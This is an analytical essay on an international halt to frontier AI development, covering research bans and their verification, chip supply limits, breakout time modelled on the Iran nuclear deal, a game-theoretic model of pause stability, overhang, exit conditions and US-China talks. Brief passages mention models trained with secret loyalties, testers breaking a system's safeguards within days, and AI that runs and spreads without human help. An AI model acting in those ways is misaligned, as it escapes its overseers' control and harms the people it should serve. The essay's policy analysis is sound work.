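The MIRI agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research into better AI chips and into ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, which could include further work on methods like DiLoCo. The restrictions would also apply to approaches other than machine learning, so they could cover Byrnes's brain-like algorithms.

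An office within the agreement's technical body would classify research into more efficient AI as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled research, but their governments would monitor it and share it with the office. Conducting, funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research would be illegal.

Research on particular applications would stay legal. Scher and colleagues list medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate models and robots for specific tasks, and say the agreement should encourage such work. The boundary will often be hard to draw, because a better way to train a model of proteins might also be a better way to train a chatbot. Google researchers presented the transformer, which most chatbots now use, in 2017 mainly as an improvement in machine translation.

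In monitored training runs, inspectors would compare the developer's code with a list of approved methods. Software could do the comparison, so no inspector would have to read a company's code. A new method in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher explains that this check is valuable because a violator who developed a better method on a few hidden chips would want a large cluster to make full use of it, and inspectors would be watching nearly all the large clusters.

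The check does not address training on hidden chips. This gap is tolerable if most efficiency gains require large-scale training, because a violator with a small cluster would then benefit little from the new method.

Better data is harder to regulate than better methods, and in Patel and Han's experiments it accounted for more of the progress. An approved training program can produce a better model if it is given better examples. Scher suggests limiting how much of the data AI may generate, which models may generate it, or which subjects it may cover. But inspectors would need proof of what data a developer used, and the techniques for providing that proof aren't ready.

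### How inspectors might verify a research ban

Scher lists 28 ways to check that a country is obeying a research ban or to make violations less likely.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, resident auditors, review before publication | Inspectors have to be sure they see all the code |
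| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods, data and what people ask models to do | They miss undeclared chips |
| Spread of know-how and AI researchers | 3 | Tighter security for algorithms, data and weights | Well-resourced states can probably steal them |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most in detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for informants and their families. For declared companies, Scher prefers automated checks, with human review only when something looks suspicious.

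Limits on this research would be easier to enforce because few people can do it. Scher roughly estimates tens of thousands worldwide, few enough for governments to identify most of them. Most would probably stop if the work became a crime, and investors would leave too. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. However, the remaining effort could be unusually dangerous if much of it came from a well-funded state project.

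Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, but often only a few. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and the MIRI agreement lets anyone keep twice that many unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors have a better chance of finding later experiments, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need more chips to find out which.

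If AI could do research, a secret project would no longer need to recruit experts who might reveal it. It would only need to run enough copies of a model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since they could run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

Governments could respond by scanning requests to AI models for forbidden research, or by making chips run only approved models. The nearest precedent for an approved list is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record. Scher also suggests keeping new models bad at AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of their training data, but this can't affect models that people have already downloaded. Monitoring AI systems that do research raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers.

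Scher remains unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban. The people-based methods could start soon, but automation would weaken them more than other methods.

### Costs to science and to safety research

A ban on publishing and teaching would seriously restrict academic freedom. The stricter measures on Scher's list include monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure offices where phones aren't allowed. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues hope the rules would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the rules might have to be fairly broad within AI.

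Some supporters of a research ban respond to the charge that it is authoritarian by arguing that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That risk justifies some loss of freedom if the ban prevents superintelligence. If Byrnes is right that nobody can police small-scale research, the public would lose freedom and get little in return.

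The effect on safety research is a more awkward problem, since a halt is meant to give that research time. Safety researchers often need to train models in new ways, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, thinks nobody can learn to make AI safe without improving algorithms somewhat. Byrnes studies the brain because he wants safety methods ready before anyone builds brain-like AI, but a cautious official might well classify his work as banned research. It would be better to put such work in the controlled class, provided that reviewers know the field and decide quickly.

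### Publish everything or keep it secret

Plan A, by contrast, would have companies publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments as they went along, and keep secret only the weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information. Training runs would keep growing, from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, while the United States and China tried to slow algorithmic progress.

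The plan argues that companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if they couldn't keep them from competitors. Outsiders could also check whether a new model was safe, and a company or government would find it harder to train a secret loyalty into one. Its rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders, compared with 14% if researchers worked sealed inside a data centre. The plan accepts these leaks on the grounds that bad regulation is more dangerous than secret projects.

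On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee who had recently led an assessment of AI companies argues that if companies published their research, outsiders could follow up on whatever looked odd and see for themselves whether a company was obeying a rule. During the assessment, METR had to decide in advance what to ask and justify everything it wanted to make public. Company lawyers and press officers vetted the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them. When more people finally could, they raised many points the group had not considered. The employee concedes that publication would require companies to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

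One critic of Plan A wants governments to restrict the spread of ideas instead. The critic argues that most advances in AI came from researchers giving away what they had learned, as Google did with the transformer. Under this proposal, only people with security clearances could do advanced work, and sharing it would be a serious crime, as it is for some research on radar and nuclear weapons. The United States and China would each keep officials in the other's laboratories at all times. Another participant in the debate objects that both governments would then know about any dangerous algorithm and could run it in secret. The critic agrees that this would be very bad, but still prefers two governments having the algorithm to everyone having it.

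The argument about incentives is the weakest part of the case for publication. A company can profit from being first even if rivals copy it within months, and many researchers would rather publish than keep secrets. A member of the AI Futures Project has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The argument about oversight is much better, but it applies mainly if developers keep training new models. Under a complete halt there would be no new frontier models to assess, while published algorithms would still help secret projects. Publication also can't be undone, whereas governments can relax secrecy later if it turns out to be a mistake.

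### Squeezing the supply of chips

Other supporters of restraint would sharply cut the supply of chips instead of regulating ideas, and let algorithms advance as fast as the remaining chips allow. One of them guesses that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A more drastic proposal is to destroy many existing chips, the chip factories and the EUV machines, and to disperse the teams that know how to build them. Its proposer expects that rebuilding everything and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years.

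Their main reason is that governments are better at controlling objects than ideas. The proponent of the drastic version imagines an Indian company publishing a dataset that seems only to make its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that it also makes the model smarter, but the American regulator has 200 staff and a dozen other complaints to handle. By the time the two governments have discussed it, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The proponent doubts such regulation could more than halve the pace of progress.

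The evidence on scale favours this approach over Plan A. Forethought points out that good algorithms become easier to notice as computing power grows. With the chips of 2026, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as the design it replaced, so researchers would soon notice it. Adding chips therefore makes it harder for a government to hold back algorithms, while limiting chips also slows algorithmic progress.

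The AI Futures Project replies that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner a greater advantage in a world with few others, especially after years of quiet improvement in algorithms. The proponent answers that most chips probably fail within about five years and a secret project could not replace them. A deep cut in chip supply would also remove much of the existing AI that a halt was meant to leave in use. MIRI's draft would let its Executive Council impose a milder limit, holding yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth.

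None of this would help against an algorithm that runs on a gaming graphics card. Someone who finds Byrnes convincing has to either hope that nobody discovers it or try to restrict the research after all.

### Whether ideas revive the proliferation objection

Ideas are even harder to take back than software. A researcher can memorise a valuable training method and carry it to another country. Someone else may also discover it independently, which doesn't happen with a file of weights.

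Advocates answered the original objection by distinguishing the spread of existing capabilities from the creation of stronger ones. That answer doesn't work as well for ideas, because someone who copies a training method could use it to help train a model stronger than any in existence, while copying a model only spreads abilities that already exist.

However, whoever obtains the method still needs chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a leaked method reduces this to 10²⁵. A violator would then need about 1,600 H100s running at 40% of full speed for six months, which inspectors have some chance of finding. If the method reduced it to 10²², two H100s would be enough. The objection therefore applies in full only to ideas that need very little hardware. Some know-how, such as huge collections of training tasks or software tuned to particular chips, is also hard to pass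 on.

A research ban has to reduce the number of new ideas, which it can do without stopping every researcher. It doesn't have to recall ideas already in circulation, as long as the cap is low enough to make them safe. The methods that companies have discovered but not published are a more immediate problem. Scher estimates that the open-source community's knowledge is perhaps several months behind the frontier, and recommends securing the methods it doesn't yet know. But many of these secrets are small enough to remember, and the people who know them would need new jobs when a halt began.

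## How long a halt could hold

Suppose all four premises are true today: existing models are safe to leave in use, only very large training runs could produce something dangerous, inspectors can control the chips, and governments can lower the cap fast enough. A halt can still fail later, because chips and knowledge build up while it lasts and governments change their minds. How long it could hold depends largely on how much warning its members would get if one of them broke it.

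### Breakout time and the Iran deal

Arms-control negotiators measure this warning as breakout time, and the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers is the best-known agreement designed around it. Before the deal, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The negotiators wanted that to take at least a year, so that inspectors would notice an attempt and other governments could respond before it succeeded. Iran could continue a civilian nuclear programme, but it could keep only 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and have only about 5,000 centrifuges running to enrich more. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran kept to it.

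The supporter of a pause who suggested destroying the weights of GPT-6 in September 2026 modeled the proposal on the Iran deal. Governments would set limits so that a skilled, well-resourced team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks. The margin is wide because the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even then, the supporter wants at least one year to remain, since the leaders of many institutions meet only once a year.

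In this scheme, permitted models correspond to the uranium stock and permitted chips to the centrifuges. Governments can allow stronger models if they allow fewer chips, or more chips if they allow only weaker models. For example, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave the same breakout time as allowing nothing better than Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If someone published a more efficient training method or released a model above the limit, governments would withdraw the strongest permitted models or reduce the number of permitted chips.

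The supporter guesses that, at the current pace, AI is one to two years from improving itself. If so, there is no margin today against anyone with an AI company's resources, though there might be one against a violator with far fewer chips. Cotra's formula implies that research with a quarter of the computing power goes half as fast. Suppose a company with a million H100-equivalents is one year from a dangerous model. An equally skilled team with 100,000 would then need about three years, and one with 10,000 would need ten. A determined state might be able to hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000, so the margin could just about hold against a secret project, but not against a state that expelled the inspectors and kept all its chips.

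### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb takes, and inspectors can weigh what a country has. Nobody knows how far current models are from dangerous ones, so any figure for AI breakout time is a guess about both that distance and how fast a developer could cover it.

Progress also speeds up along the way because strong models help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the distance probably takes less time than the fifth before it. The September proposal contrasts this with uranium, where each pound takes the same work. That holds for producing more uranium at a given level of enrichment, but not for enriching it further. Uranium enriched to 20% has already had about nine-tenths of the work that weapons-grade uranium needs, which is why the Iran deal limited the level of enrichment as well as the amount. A limit on permitted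 models would serve the same purpose. The real difference from AI is that enriched uranium doesn't help anyone build better centrifuges, whereas strong models do help build better models.

Iran also had no bomb when it signed, whereas millions of AI chips are already in use and each can contribute to a violation. AI is easier to control only in its supply chain, because ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, while centrifuge parts have Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers.

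### Gan's model of a joint pause

A breakout time that is long enough at first may shrink even if everyone obeys the rules. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

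If only the leader stops, diffusion fades as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. Catching up therefore takes longer than six months. When both countries' own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the lead, or 12 months.

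If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed therefore doubles every year. On these assumptions, a follower that secretly resumes work a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12.

Whether the agreement survives depends on what each government expects to gain. On Gan's scale, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If monitoring exposes a violator in time, the other country resumes development and both end up racing. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a violator, in findings per month, and w the number of months before the violator catches up. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

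3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that mw has to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m on the same scale. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between cooperating and racing, so m can be at most 0.056 and w has to be at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months a violator needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Most a country would pay |
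|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would do better to race than to keep up the inspections needed to deter it.

"Deter" here means only to make cheating unprofitable. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to do that would expose a violator in time in only 32% of cases. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10% would cost about 5.2 on Gan's scale, more than three times what either country would pay. A government that feared for its survival would probably want that protection, and might also value cooperation much more.

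### Which assumptions decide the date

Month 18.9 is an example rather than a forecast, because Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the model. Gan writes that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The lead and the catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. In Gan's tests, the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring changed the date most.

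| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
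| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The figure of 31.8 months understates the effect of cheaper monitoring. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 a violator no longer has time to catch up before the restart. Cooperation is therefore the better choice for as long as cheating could succeed. The trend in Gan's figures suggests that a longer pause with the same cheap monitoring would fail after about three years.

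Chips are probably accumulating more slowly than Gan assumes. The date arrives when research capacity has roughly tripled, which requires nine times the computing power. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured in chip sales, this ninefold increase would take about 29 months instead of 19. If factories only replaced worn-out chips, the catch-up time in the model would not fall at all.

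The model also gives the violator a large advantage by assuming that it secretly runs its whole research programme with all the new chips. If inspectors controlled every declared chip, a violator would have only the hidden ones and would need longer. But the model has no separate term for better training methods discovered during the pause, which would shorten the time even if nobody bought another chip.

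The only punishment in the model is to start racing again, and that threat may not be credible. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. When Gan substitutes the 80% from the paper's own simulation, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race too. Cooperation is then the better choice only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4. The model leaves out the sanctions and attacks on facilities that MIRI's agreement allows, which could deter a violator even if racing were too dangerous to be a credible threat.

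### A halt by one country and a joint halt

Gan's simulation suggests that a short pause by the leading country alone would reduce the risk of catastrophe almost as much as a joint one. The risk is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader stops for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, and 27% if both stop. The leader would fall behind if it paused alone for longer, but a joint pause can continue, and the risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

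These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that all danger ends once one country safely completes the most advanced system in the model. If the other country continues its less careful programme, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%. An agreement that ends without rules for what comes next might achieve very little.

The leader could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's example, it keeps its lead while using as little as 0.85% of its computing power to make models more capable. But the chance of catastrophe is then 72%, mostly because the follower has time to develop dangerous models.

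The 12-month estimate for a lone leader may also be too high, since the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed model by only three months in December 2026. With a three-month lead, Gan's simplified formula gives a catch-up time of about six months. That is a very short pause for a country acting alone, and less than the 6.9 months that a joint agreement needs at Gan's monitoring cost. The catch-up time could exceed 6.9 months if the American companies' unreleased models are further ahead than their public ones.

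### The overhang objection

A halt that holds may still cause trouble when it ends. Companies will have more chips than when the halt began, and researchers may have better ideas that nobody has tried at full scale. Critics call this unused potential an overhang. They fear that developers will use it all at once, making years of progress in a few months and leaving less time to study each model before the next one.

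Suppose a halt lasts five years, the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and training methods become three times as efficient each year. When the halt ends, developers could train with about 100 times as many chips and get 243 times as much from each, a combined increase of about 24,000-fold. OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026 may have been a small version of such a jump, if gw is right that it came from using two years of accumulated research at once.

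The example assumes that a halt wouldn't affect investment, which is unlikely. Companies that couldn't train larger models would probably buy fewer chips, although they would still want some to serve more customers. A research ban that cut progress to a tenth of its usual pace would leave methods only 1.7 times as efficient after five years. A jump would also be less dangerous if people had learned during the halt how to make strong models safe. In Gan's model, one year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds, but that figure also depends on the AI Futures Project's guesses.

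Limiting chip production, as MIRI's draft allows, is the more reliable remedy. It reduces the overhang however the halt ends, and it stops the main cause of the shrinking response time in Gan's model. But it leaves fewer chips for running existing AI.

Governments could instead let chips accumulate and raise the cap in steps when the halt ends. With 100 times as many chips, they might allow ten times as much computation, test the resulting models for six months, and then decide whether to allow ten times more. Better methods would improve models even at the old cap, so governments would need to lower the cap during the halt. A gradual exit also requires inspectors to stay after the halt. It offers no protection if the agreement collapses, which is when the jump would be most dangerous.

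### Planning the exit

Few proposals specify in detail when a halt should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks for guidance in earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly deal with members who want to leave early.

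A halt could end because governments publicly withdraw from it, even if its inspectors never miss a violation. Governments have openly left or suspended other agreements. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and later from the Paris climate agreement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many other members don't recognise its withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, before it expired.

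Finke rates possible conditions for raising a compute cap by how well they reflect the real risk, how easily members could verify them, how much freedom they leave governments and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

| Condition | Reflects the risk | Verifiable | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
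| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

The condition for ending a halt that best reflects the risk is also hard to define. Finke suggests that governments could ask for a capable model that resists all attempts by well-paid testers to make it produce harmful output, or one whose outputs researchers can fully explain. One system held out fairly well through 3,000 hours of such testing, but several people broke it completely within five days of its opening to the public. According to Finke, MIRI's conditions for ending its halt include an "established consensus" on methods for aligning superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

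Finke recommends starting with a five-year limit and creating an organisation to work out the conditions during that time. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice.

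This plan is weak if the members disagree, because a country that expects to win a race could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the limit to expire. Finke also warns that developers who expect no renewal could use the time before a fixed end date to prepare, which would add to the overhang. A better rule might keep the limit in place until the members agree to raise it, but governments would be less willing to sign that.

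### An early halt or a late pause

MIRI wants to stop now and is prepared to wait decades. The AI Futures Project would let development continue under supervision for several more years. In its scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan writes that in this scenario the United States and China make their deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. By 2035 the largest training runs would use a hundred million times as much computation as MIRI's cap allows.

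The late pause has advantages. Governments would have six years between the deal and the pause to build verification equipment and learn to use it. Researchers could study much more capable models and use them in safety work. The project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and the late pause would also let people enjoy more of the benefits of AI. That might make the agreement easier to defend.

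But most of the reply to the proliferation objection no longer holds if the pause comes late. A model at the level of top human experts could do AI research, so it would meet Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous, and governments would have to control inference as well as training. Any violator would also start much closer to superintelligence and have far more chips available. In Gan's model, progress with the same computing power is ten times as fast when AI has overtaken human scientists as when it first automates programming.

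A five-year pause and one lasting decades would both run longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The five-year pause would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in chips or stronger penalties, and the longer one would need research restrictions that held for that long too. An early halt leaves more room for mistakes because its members start further from danger.

Plan A allows for a delay longer than ten years. Its scenario includes an alternative, Plan S, which aims for more than 25. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A participant who prefers the longer delay wants to use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people can decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The co-author replied that doing this for most people is very unlikely even within 60 years. Supporters of a very long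 halt need to explain what will have changed by the end, and better safety research is a more plausible answer than greater human intelligence.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said a pause was impossible because China would not join. That is a good argument against an American pause that lasts longer than the American lead. But it is only a prediction about China's response to a joint halt, and governments can test it by proposing one to China.

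China and the United States have not gone that far. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House gave matching accounts. The American name is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about preventing superintelligence.

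CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. On 28 September, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported China's positive public response.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent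 on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

All this is far from a halt, but some of it could help with one. Barnett recommends that the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models are, partly to build the trust that inspections would need. Exchanging testing methods is a modest step in that direction. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed them at nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Leaders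 might accept them again if they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe.

### What governments could not undo

Waiting for that change of mind has a cost, because some developments would make a later halt harder or impossible. Barnett lists fifteen and judges how easily governments could reverse each. Five are almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in training methods;
- new kinds of AI, or large gains from longer reasoning;
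- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of AI that can run and spread without human help.

The first two are matters of degree, because governments can respond by lowering the cap for as long as they can monitor the hardware the lower cap covers. The other three could make a halt on training alone impossible in one step, because nobody can verifiably recall a model.

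Barnett rates six other developments as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, improvements in distributed training, and society's growing dependence on AI. A war between the United States and China would probably belong with these, since it would cut off negotiations and give both countries more reason to race.

The remaining four are reversible: companies' political influence, successful tampering with chip monitors, weak enforcement, and states' refusal to accept international verification. Bessent's objection falls under the last. China or the United States could refuse inspections this year and accept them in 2028, but by then the models and methods they would have to control may be very different.
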